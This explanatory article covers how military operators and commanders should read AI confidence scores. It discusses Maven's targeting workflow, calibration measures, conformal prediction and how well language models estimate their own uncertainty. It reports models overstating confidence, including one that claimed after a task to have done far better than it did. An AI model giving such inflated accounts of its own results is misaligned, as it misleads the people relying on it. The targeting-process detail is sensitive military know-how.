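# Training military operators and commanders to interpret AI uncertainty

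## Where operators and commanders meet AI confidence figures

Armed forces increasingly use AI software to find possible targets, rank options and answer questions. Some of its outputs include a measure of uncertainty, expressed as a score, a probability or a hedged phrase. Training in AI uncertainty teaches operators and commanders to interpret that measure. Operators work directly with the outputs and act on them or pass them on. Commanders make decisions based on what operators and staff report.

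In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, Daniel Eichler, a US military pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer, imagine a near-future reconnaissance soldier who stops on a trail and sends a pocket-sized drone ahead. Fifteen minutes later, his tablet alerts him that three adult men are one kilometre away and closing. The software estimates a 59 percent chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. It offers him three options: investigate further, hand the track to a larger remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike.

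If the 59 percent figure behaves like a true probability, which the developer has to check against real outcomes, then of every 100 groups that the software rated like this one, about 59 would turn out hostile and 41 would not. Eichler and Thompson expect soldiers to simplify. One will treat 59 percent as a coin toss, and another will treat it as well over half and therefore bound to happen. The coin-toss reading is at least close to the arithmetic, while the other ignores the 41 groups in every 100 that are not hostile. The soldier also can't choose among the three options from the figure alone. He needs information the software may lack, such as how fighters in this particular valley dress. In their War on the Rocks essay, Eichler and Thompson argue from experience rather than from a test of soldiers, but the difficulty they describe also occurs, in a less tidy form, in real headquarters.

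### What a command system does

A command system gathers reports and sensor data for a headquarters and supports decisions about forces and targets. Much of the literature uses the wider term "decision support system". In a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Arthur Holland Michel defines these as computerized tools that display, combine or analyse information, or propose options, while a person makes the decision. Examples include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System, which is the best documented.

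Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 account from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Maven puts them on a single map with the positions of friendly forces.

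Users see several kinds of AI output. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with a yellow box. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike a chosen target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Language models answer typed questions and help analysts develop possible courses of action. The yellow boxes concern what is on the ground, the rankings concern what would work best, and a language model's answer can mix the two. A user who has learned to doubt the boxes sensibly has therefore not necessarily learned to do the same with the other outputs.

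*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) notes that Maven adapts its interface to the user's role and clearance. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) outlines what such systems can offer different users. An air defender gets airborne objects that might be a threat and the units able to intercept them. A logistics planner gets the units most likely to run short of ammunition. A combatant commander, who runs operations across a region of the world, gets unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour and suggested responses.

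AI confidence figures now have a large audience. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences, and CSIS infers roughly 80,000 users from Palantir's claims about growth. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened accounts to all its commands, including the reserves, in October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer also counts logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses. Many who now need to judge these outputs have presumably never worked as imagery analysts.

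### One detection's way through a headquarters

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. One of the corps's targeting officers described the steps for using it, as they stood in 2023, in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. A reader can follow a single detection through these steps and consider what could happen to its uncertainty at each one.

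Models search optical or radar satellite images for classes of equipment such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The search is hard because the objects take up so little of the image. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as head of the agency that produced Maven's computer-vision models, told The Cipher Brief that the object fills about 0.02 percent of the picture, whereas a traveller's face fills some 80 percent of an airport passport camera's view.

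Models of this type usually give each candidate object a score, and the software discards candidates below a set minimum. Public accounts don't give Maven's minimum, but a commercial product shows how this works. The satellite company Planet explains in *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?* that its scores run from 0.3 to 1, so a candidate at 0.29 would never reach the customer. Planet also gives users a filter that leaves only the higher-scoring boxes on the map. The weakest detections, and the uncertainty they would have shown, can therefore be removed before anyone looks at the output.

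In the XVIII Airborne Corps, the surviving detections appear on a live map layer that the whole staff sees. Neither the Field Artillery Association article nor the CSIS account mentions a score next to the box, and it is unclear whether Maven's ordinary users see one. Leaving it off would be defensible. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), which collects advice for makers of software in general, recommends translating confidence values into categories that people already understand and, where confidence tracks quality, not showing low-confidence results at all. It makes an exception for settings where people expect statistical information, which might include a headquarters. If a designer rounds the scores into categories, 0.81 and 0.97 may both become "high", and the operator can no longer tell them apart.

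Next, analysts accept or reject each detection, so the result is a yes or a no whatever the score was. Their answers also help developers improve the models. The staff then vet the accepted detections against documents the commander has already approved: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, the standards a report must meet before it counts as a target, and a matrix of how and when to attack each kind. Approved targets go into Maven's Target Workbench, which sends them to the artillery's fire-control system or publishes them as tracks on a military data link. In a January 2023 exercise, the corps used the first route to send targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. It used the second to send targets to an air operations centre, after which a B-52 dropped live bombs on a range in North Carolina.

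The article also mentions no score at any of these later steps. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a problem that can arise here, in which one component commits to an answer while still uncertain and passes it on without the uncertainty, and the next component treats it as settled. The paper is about chains of AI programs, so it applies only loosely to a military staff, where human analysts can resolve a doubt before they pass a target on. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he wants several overlapping sources behind a positive identification. If an analyst has compared the image with an intercepted signal, the model's original 0.6 is out of date and dropping it does no harm. Dropping the score is harmful when nobody has made that comparison and the next person in line has no way of knowing that.

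There is little time for the comparison. According to Probasco, Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. Split evenly among a cell of 20 people, that would leave each person 72 seconds per decision.

A confidence figure often changes form for the last time in speech. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe how staffs build a shared picture through conversation, chat messages and briefings. In these exchanges, a number can become "probable launcher". A commander can't tell from that phrase whether the model's score was 0.6 or 0.9, or whether "probable" is the analyst's own opinion.

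### The forms uncertainty takes

The soldier's 59 percent is only one kind of figure. The ICRC report observes that there are generally no accepted standards for conveying uncertainty to users, and that no single measure would do for all of it, since doubt about where an object is calls for a different measure from doubt about how fast it is moving. An operator may meet any of these:

- A detection score, such as Planet's, attached to one box in one image. It ranks how strongly the model responds to that spot as an object of the kind it is looking for.
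- A class probability, which divides the possibilities among labels. A vehicle might come up as 70 percent tank, 20 percent self-propelled gun and 10 percent something else. The soldier's figure belongs here, with two labels, hostile and not hostile.
- An interval, for quantities. A convoy might arrive between 14:00 and 14:40, or a target might lie within some distance of a grid reference. The ICRC report cites coordinates from early in the 2003 Iraq war that were accurate only to within 100 metres, which matters a good deal if there are houses in the circle.
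- A set of candidate answers, for example "tank or self-propelled gun", with no commitment to either. A longer list means a less certain model.
- An overall reliability figure, which describes the system's record and not the case at hand. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, gives about 60 percent correct identification for Maven against 84 percent for human analysts, and under 30 percent for Maven in bad weather or poor visibility. Those numbers are old for a system that changes this quickly, and an "overall" figure doesn't show which objects the errors fell on.
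- A verbal hedge from a language model, such as "this may be a command post".

Readers do notice hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment with advice about moves on a game board, participants rated hedged advice about 25 points less confident than advice in a condition with a visible board. The quality of their decisions was about the same in both. The study did not test military staff, and readers who notice lower confidence may still not know how often "may be" turns out right. CSIS reports that Anthropic's model Claude has powered Maven's language functions and that the Pentagon has ordered its vendors to remove it. Another model may use the same words more or less readily than Claude does, so operators' experience with Claude's phrasing might mislead them.

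Even a plain confidence score is an imperfect guide to whether a particular answer is right because, according to the ICRC report, it reflects how closely an object matches patterns the system has encountered before. The score also doesn't account for errors in the source data, such as the outdated data that Military Times points to in the strike on a school at Minab in Iran.

### Trust, reliance and error

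Research on how people use such figures relies on a small vocabulary. Everyday speech blurs several of the terms, trust and reliance above all.

| Term | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation | A watch officer expects the detector to be useful on a cloudy night |
| Reliance | What the person does: following, checking or overriding an output | An analyst accepts a yellow box without opening the image |
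| Trust calibration | The match between a person's trust and what the system can in fact do | An analyst trusts the detector in clear weather and doubts it in snow, where it really is worse |
| Automation bias | Over-reliance on automated advice, such as following it when it is wrong | A lookout correctly calls an aircraft friendly, then switches to "enemy" because the AI does |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting algorithmic advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative | A lookout keeps a wrong "friendly" against an AI with a better record |
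| Hit | A target correctly flagged | The model boxes a real missile launcher |
| Miss | A target not flagged | A launcher under netting gets no box |
| False alarm | A non-target flagged | The model boxes a fuel truck as a launcher |
| Base rate | How common the thing sought is among everything the system examines | Ten of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are launchers, or one in a thousand |

The two lookouts are simplified from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They gave a first answer, then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, so researchers could see whether the advice changed the answer and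 whether the change was an improvement. The experiment conveyed "confidence" by telling respondents how thoroughly the adviser had been tested and trained. That is closer to an overall reliability figure put into words than to a score for each aircraft, and results from one kind of cue may not hold for the other.

How much people trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. A soldier under fire may follow advice he distrusts because he has no time to check it, and an analyst who trusts the detector completely may still open every image because the rules require it. Madison and colleagues warn that too little trust leads people to leave a useful system unused, while blind trust leads them to misjudge risk and over-rely on the machine.

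### The operator's task and the commander's

An operator reads one output at a time and considers whether the detection box is on a launcher or a fuel truck, whether to give the confidence score any weight in the current weather, and whether there is a second source to check. The operator then accepts the output, rejects it or looks again, and reports the result, including any remaining doubt.

Commanders approve target lists and selection standards in advance, and so decide how good a detection must be before anyone sees it as a target. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more misses. No individual operator can make that tradeoff for the whole force. To make it well, a commander needs to know how the system performs across many cases, and the score on a single detection is little help with that.

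Confidence figures do not cover some of the judgments a commander must make. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes the military targeting cycle in six phases: setting objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing the available means, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing it afterwards. AI mostly supports target development, the analysis of means and the mission itself. International humanitarian law forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and Dorsey fears that commanders given a flow of numbers will be tempted to treat this judgment as a calculation. Even a confidence score of 0.99 does not show that an attack is lawful. The ICRC report gives the example of a system that correctly detects an enemy soldier whom it would be unlawful to kill because he is out of the fight,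 as when he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to go on.

Otherwise, a commander depends on other people's reading of the figures. Madison and colleagues stress that commanders rely heavily on staff to process information and make recommendations. They also see an advantage in human teams, because one can ask a person to explain the analysis behind a conclusion, while an AI model may be too opaque to give a usable answer. If the soldier on the trail radios back "probable hostiles", his commander can ask why he judged them probable and whether he has taken a second look.

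## How a confidence figure is computed and checked

The arithmetic that produces a figure like the soldier's 59 percent guarantees little more than a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't include any check against real outcomes.

### From an image to a score

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Developers adjust a network's settings until it labels a large set of example images correctly. The network receives an image as a grid of brightness values and processes it in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, so early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to larger shapes, such as a turret. The last layer produces one raw number per label, called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative.

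A final step, the softmax function, turns the logits into scores. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by the total:

score for label k = e^(logit of k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all labels)

Suppose a vehicle gets a logit of 1.95 for "tank", 0.69 for "self-propelled gun" and 0 for "something else". The exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The screen shows "tank, 70 percent".

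Softmax divides by the total, so the scores sum to one whatever is in the picture. If the only labels are tank, self-propelled gun and truck, the scores for a photograph of a barn still add up to 100 percent across those three. Software that scores each detection box separately often uses a related function, the sigmoid, which converts a single logit to a number between 0 and 1 and, like softmax, doesn't check the result against the truth.

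Training also tends to push scores too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a likely mechanism. During training, the penalty for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the score the network gave the correct label. The penalty is 0.36 for a correct answer scored at 0.70 and 0.01 for one scored at 0.99. Once the network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty by raising the scores. New images are harder for the network than its training images, but it still gives them high scores.

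### Comparing scores with outcomes

A model has perfect statistical calibration if, for every score p, the share of right answers among outputs with that score is p. For example, of 100 detections scored 0.80, 80 are right. To check calibration, a developer runs the model on images that were not used in training and whose true content people have established, sorts the detections into bins by score, and compares the average score in each bin with the share that were right. On a plot of this comparison, called a reliability diagram, a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

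The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n_b is the number of detections in a bin and N is the total across all bins. The table shows the calculation for an invented test of a launcher detector on 200 detections.

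| Score | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.085, and nearly all of it comes from the most confident bin. An operator who hears that the scores are "off by 8.5 points on average" and acts only on detections at 0.95 will underestimate the false alarms. A score of 0.95 implies 5 false alarms in 100, but the detector produces 20. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.15, which is more useful to this operator than the average.

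ECE has other weaknesses. It measures the size of the gaps but not their direction, so it doesn't show that the detector is overconfident at the top of its confidence range and slightly underconfident at the bottom. It also depends on how the developer draws the bins. With all 200 detections in a single bin, the errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.065. Small bins are unreliable too. With 24 of 40 detections correct, the true rate could plausibly be between about 45 and 74 percent, so the gap at 0.55 may be due to chance, but the gap at 0.95 is too large for that explanation.

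The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between each detection's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the detection was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. At a confidence of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right detection and 0.9025 for a wrong one. The Brier score for the 200 detections is 0.196, compared with 0.25 if every detection had a confidence of 0.5. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability he believes.

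### Calibrated and still useless

A hypothetical second detector draws the same 200 boxes and gives every one a confidence of 0.745. Its ECE is zero because 149 of the 200 boxes, or 74.5 percent, are correct. Its Brier score is 0.190, slightly better than the first detector's 0.196. The scores are calibrated, but because they are all the same, they have no resolution and can't help an operator find the 51 false alarms.

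ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use the same idea as a yardstick for language models. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, knows nothing, and gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

The first detector has some resolution, but not much. Its AUROC, a common measure of resolution, is about 0.60. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 when they separate them completely.

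Scores can also have useful resolution but very poor calibration. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis and state its chance of solving each one. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated chance was 61.7 percent, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, and it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. The stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but a mathematician would still have saved time by using them only to decide which problems to try first.

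Analysts in an imagery cell can use scores with good resolution and poor calibration to decide which detections to review first, but a commander can't use those scores to estimate how many detections are wrong.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest repair, called histogram binning, is to replace each score with the frequency measured in the test. In the worked example, the developer would relabel 0.95 as 0.80 and 0.55 as 0.60. This brings the ECE on those 200 detections to zero by construction, so the developer needs fresh images to check whether the repair holds. The Brier score falls from 0.196 to 0.184, now better than the constant detector's 0.190. The improvement is modest because accuracy differs so little between the bins.

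Temperature scaling adjusts all the scores with one number, the temperature T. Before applying softmax, the software divides every logit by T, which the developer chooses to fit a set of held-back images. With T = 2, the vehicle's scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. "Tank" still has the highest score, so accuracy doesn't change. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. It is still a standard baseline. When there are only two labels, temperature scaling also keeps the ranking of cases the same, so it can't add resolution.

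Both repairs assume that future images resemble the held-back ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution shift, as might happen when a detector tested in summer is used in snow.

To build an ensemble, the developer trains several networks for the same task from different random starting points and averages their scores. If five networks score "tank" at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the average is 0.68, and the disagreement is a warning that would not appear in a single network's score. Running five networks takes about five times the computing of one, which matters on a small drone.

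Quantities such as arrival times need a prediction interval. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, borrows a three-model method from river-flow forecasting. The deployed model makes the prediction, a second model learns how far the true value tends to lie above such predictions, and a third learns how far below. The developer then widens or narrows both margins until the intended share of past cases falls outside the interval. For a 90 percent interval on 200 past convoys, 10 should have arrived later than the interval and 10 earlier. Moore's concept paper cites results only from river-flow forecasting, so it is still an open question how well the method works on battlefield data. Moore also wrote in 2023 that most systems in use near the front did not quantify uncertainty.

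### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and attaches a guarantee to the set. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the method builds on an existing model instead of solving the prediction problem from scratch.

In the common version, the developer chooses a tolerable error rate, say 10 percent, and holds back 99 labelled images. For each image, the developer subtracts the true label's score from 1, so a large value means the network gave the true label a low score. The developer then sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff, because 90 percent of 100, the number of images plus one, is 90. For a new image, with a cutoff of 0.85, the software lists every label with a score of at least 0.15 (1 − 0.85). For the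 vehicle with scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, it lists "tank or self-propelled gun".

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the guarantee that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90 percent, on average over the draw of the held-back images and the new case. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that the guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the held-back cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. It holds even if the network is poor, though the sets are then longer.

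The 90 percent guarantee holds only on average, so coverage can be much lower in some conditions. For example, 900 of 1,000 images might show clear weather, with the true label in the set 864 times, and 100 might show snow, with the true label in the set 36 times. Coverage would be 90 percent overall but 36 percent in snow. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a set containing only "tank" has a 90 percent chance of being right, because it averages over sets of all sizes. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that no method can, in general, guarantee 90 percent coverage for every individual input without resorting to degenerate sets, such as ones that list every label.

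The guarantee also needs enough held-back data. At 99 percent coverage with fewer than 99 held-back images, the procedure lists every possible label for every new image, so an operator would at least notice that something was wrong.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A score of 0.5 can have two different causes. A launcher and a fuel truck may look identical from a certain height, in which case no amount of training data will let the model tell them apart in that image. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the vehicle may be a new variant missing from the training images. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Definitions vary. Moore reserves "aleatoric" for randomness that remains whatever the equipment, which excludes uncertainty caused by a poor camera, since a better camera would fix it.

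The distinction affects what the operator does next. If the image is ambiguous, a second look from another angle or sensor may resolve the ambiguity. If the vehicle is unfamiliar to the model, a sharper picture may only produce the same bad answer, so the operator should ask a human analyst and report the gap to whoever maintains the model. A softmax score doesn't distinguish the two cases. An ensemble can help distinguish them, because its networks tend to agree on 50–50 for an ambiguous image and to disagree about an unfamiliar vehicle.

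Evidential deep learning tries to measure the difference directly, by training a network to estimate how much evidence it has for each label. According to DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which describes work by the US Army Research Laboratory and Cardiff University, such networks can detect inputs unlike their training data, and accuracy rises when the system leaves the most uncertain cases to someone else. The researchers had tested their initial methods only on simulated and academic data, leaving military data sets for future work.

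### Language models

A language model writes free text, so it has no fixed list of labels to score. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the ways of measuring its uncertainty into three families: the probabilities of the words it generates, the confidence it states when asked, and the agreement between repeated answers.

**Token probabilities.** The model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Villavicencio and colleagues calculate a figure for a whole word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and converting the average back to a probability. If "howitzer" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word gets 0.71. This measures how strongly the model favoured that wording. A model choosing between "howitzer" and "artillery piece" may produce a low figure for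 either, even if there is no doubt about what is on the ground.

The extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant makes its token probabilities less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared both versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. The ECE rose from 0.057 in the raw version to 0.109 in the chat version for Llama 3.1 (70B), and from 0.103 to 0.245 for Gemma 3 (27B). Accuracy improved slightly. When the chat versions were asked to rate answers, their confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on the method, if the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than if it presented the same answer as the user's. A developer who wants a model to grade an answer should therefore present it as someone else's.

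**Stated confidence.** Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, without access to its internals. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34 percent confidence on average, but the true probability of being right was under 10 percent. Models built to reason step by step did much better on the age-at-death questions overall, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Still, the general tendency to be overconfident on hard questions is a problem for a headquarters, because those are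 the questions for which it most needs a confidence figure.

Brier scores vary widely between models. On the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored a much worse 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than a person who guesses at random and says so. Small models that might fit on a laptop in the field look especially bad. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

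Even the good results don't transfer to other questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions that also compares stated confidence with accuracy. In Scale AI's February 2026 figures, reproduced in an encyclopedia article on the test, the calibration error was 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 46 for Claude Opus 4.6, the two best models on ConfidenceBench. The test uses a different formula from ConfidenceBench, and the article cites an outside estimate that about 30 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in its key could be wrong. Errors in the key would make a model that answered correctly look overconfident. Neither problem seems enough to explain a gap that large, and harder questions are the more likely reason. Scale AI also found that changing the prompt changed the calibration of OpenAI's o3.

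Stated confidence may also lack resolution altogether. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, guessing authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was no useful guide to which answers were right, though the models differed consistently in how confident they sounded. If that holds more widely, the gap between 90 percent from one model and 70 percent from another may reflect only how confident each model usually sounds.

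Asking a model to estimate its performance again after a task doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate figure. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which a version of Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. Human participants lowered their estimates after doing badly. The researchers collected their data over two years, so some of the models they tested are old.

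Software can compute a confidence figure by putting the same question to a model many times and counting how often the answers match. If the answers are free text, it has to group them by meaning first. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes one such method, semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The entropy is zero if ten replies all name the same building, even in different words, and higher if they split evenly between two buildings.

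Agreement among a model's repeated answers can mislead, because the model may repeat the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 40 of the 50 answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. That model dates from 2025, but an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed similar overconfidence. The GPT and Claude models also tended to share wrong answers, so if a staff gets the same reply from two companies' models, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

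The best signal probably depends on the model. In a small comparison on gpt-4.1-mini, Ding found that neither agreement nor stated confidence was clearly better. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in models that reason at length, stated confidence was a stronger signal than agreement for a similar amount of computation. Averaging stated confidence over eight answers raised the AUROC in mathematics from 71 to 81 percent, with smaller gains in other subjects. These studies used exam questions, trivia and mathematics. It is not yet known how well any of the signals works on an intelligence summary.

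### A proposed military standard

In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Reed proposed that the US Department of Defense require every piece of information in its digital systems to carry a metadata tag with a measure of its uncertainty. Reed, an Air Force major who managed a programme at a military computing centre, was writing in a personal capacity. The standard would cover ordinary equipment as well as AI. For example, a device that reads fault codes from an F-16 would tag each reading, and a model forecasting maintenance across the fleet could later use the tags.

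The tags would let software carry uncertainty forward through a calculation. If an output y depends on inputs x1, x2 and so on, each with its own uncertainty u, then:

y ± u(y) = f(x1 ± u1, x2 ± u2, …)

When independent errors add, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared individual uncertainties. If a drone's position is known to within 30 metres and the target's offset from the drone to within 40 metres, the target's position is known to within 50 metres. Reed applies the idea of combined uncertainty to video from a remotely piloted aircraft, where a commander needs to know whether the sensor is accurate, whether the video stream is intact and whether the operator had good reason to point the camera there. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.80, the probability that all three hold is their product, about 0.75.

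Commanders could then set confidence thresholds in advance. In Reed's example, software matches sensor data to objects in orbit. Above 95 percent certainty, it updates the official catalogue automatically. Between 75 and 95 percent, it looks for a match in intercepted signals or passes the case to a person.

A tag of this kind would preserve a detection's score as it passes through a headquarters, where an analyst can otherwise reduce it to a yes or a no. But the thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated. If the matching software were as overconfident at its highest scores as the launcher detector in the table, about one in five automatic updates would be wrong. Because people tend to believe official-looking numbers, a standard that required the tag without requiring a test of the scores could make matters worse.

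Reed acknowledges several difficulties. Measuring the uncertainty of each input is expensive. Developers can also estimate it with many acceptable statistical methods, so two systems' figures may not be comparable. Campaign-level calculations might need too much computing power to run in real time. In very complex systems, the accumulated uncertainty could approach 100 percent and be of no use to a commander. Reed answers that the individual tags would still show which input contributed most of the doubt. This seems right and may be the best argument for the proposal.

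### What an operator needs to know about a score

Operators need to know what the score refers to, what data it was checked on, and how far off it was, but they don't need to calculate anything. For the detector in the table, an on-screen note could read: "Chance that this box contains a launcher. Checked on 200 detections in clear desert imagery. Of 100 boxes scored 0.95, 80 were right."

An operator looking at a forest in fog would know from such a note that the check doesn't cover those conditions. The note also gives the error at the displayed score, whereas an overall ECE of 0.085 would not show the 15-point gap. For a conformal set, the note should add that the stated coverage is an average over many cases.

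A language model's confidence figure needs a longer note, covering whether the number comes from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence or repeated answers, and whether it applies to one claim or the whole reply. The note should also include the model's name and version. If a vendor replaces the model but keeps the same interface, as the Pentagon's order to remove Claude would require, the old check no longer applies, and operators should treat the new figures as untested until someone repeats the check.

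## What a confidence figure leaves out

The error rates in the note on the launcher detector's screen come from 200 detections in clear desert imagery, and they hold for similar imagery. If a headquarters uses the detector over a snowfield, or in a region with very few launchers, the screen can still show 0.95 even though a smaller share of the detections with that score are correct. The score also doesn't show whether the coordinates came from an old file. For some outputs, such as a plan for a river crossing, nobody can count right answers.

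### Snow, camouflage and new equipment

A model gives an answer even for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain why in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* by fitting a curve to 11 slightly noisy points from a parabola. Where the points lie close together, the curve follows the parabola. In a wide gap between two points, no data constrain the curve, and it drifts away from the parabola. A deep neural network, which is more flexible, could swing wildly there, yet it would still return a value for every input in the gap. Developers may not see this in testing, because they usually test on images set aside from the same collection as the training images. Their test results carry over to the field only if conditions there resemble that collection.

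*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons to expect that it won't. The paper considers a military coalition that forms quickly and deploys models trained on data from earlier operations. The surroundings are new, and the enemy changes its behaviour, sometimes to fool the models. The partners collect plenty of fresh data but have no time to clean and label it all for retraining. Analysts may also have to use a partner's software that they never trained on, because the services they can reach depend on their location and network conditions.

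A model's confidence score can differ greatly from its actual accuracy. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting model in 2021 was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its reported confidence was 90 percent. Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), by a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, describes computer vision as mature for spotting changes and tracking objects over wide areas. But it warns that a model trained on a fixed data set can quickly go out of date as adversaries modify their equipment and practise deception. The problem is worse when the model must make finer distinctions. An analyst may need to know only that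 an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from the newer T-90. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they would need for retraining, and approval processes prevent changes to the version that passed. An operator can therefore be using a model whose test results were valid at the time but no longer apply.

### How accurate Maven has been

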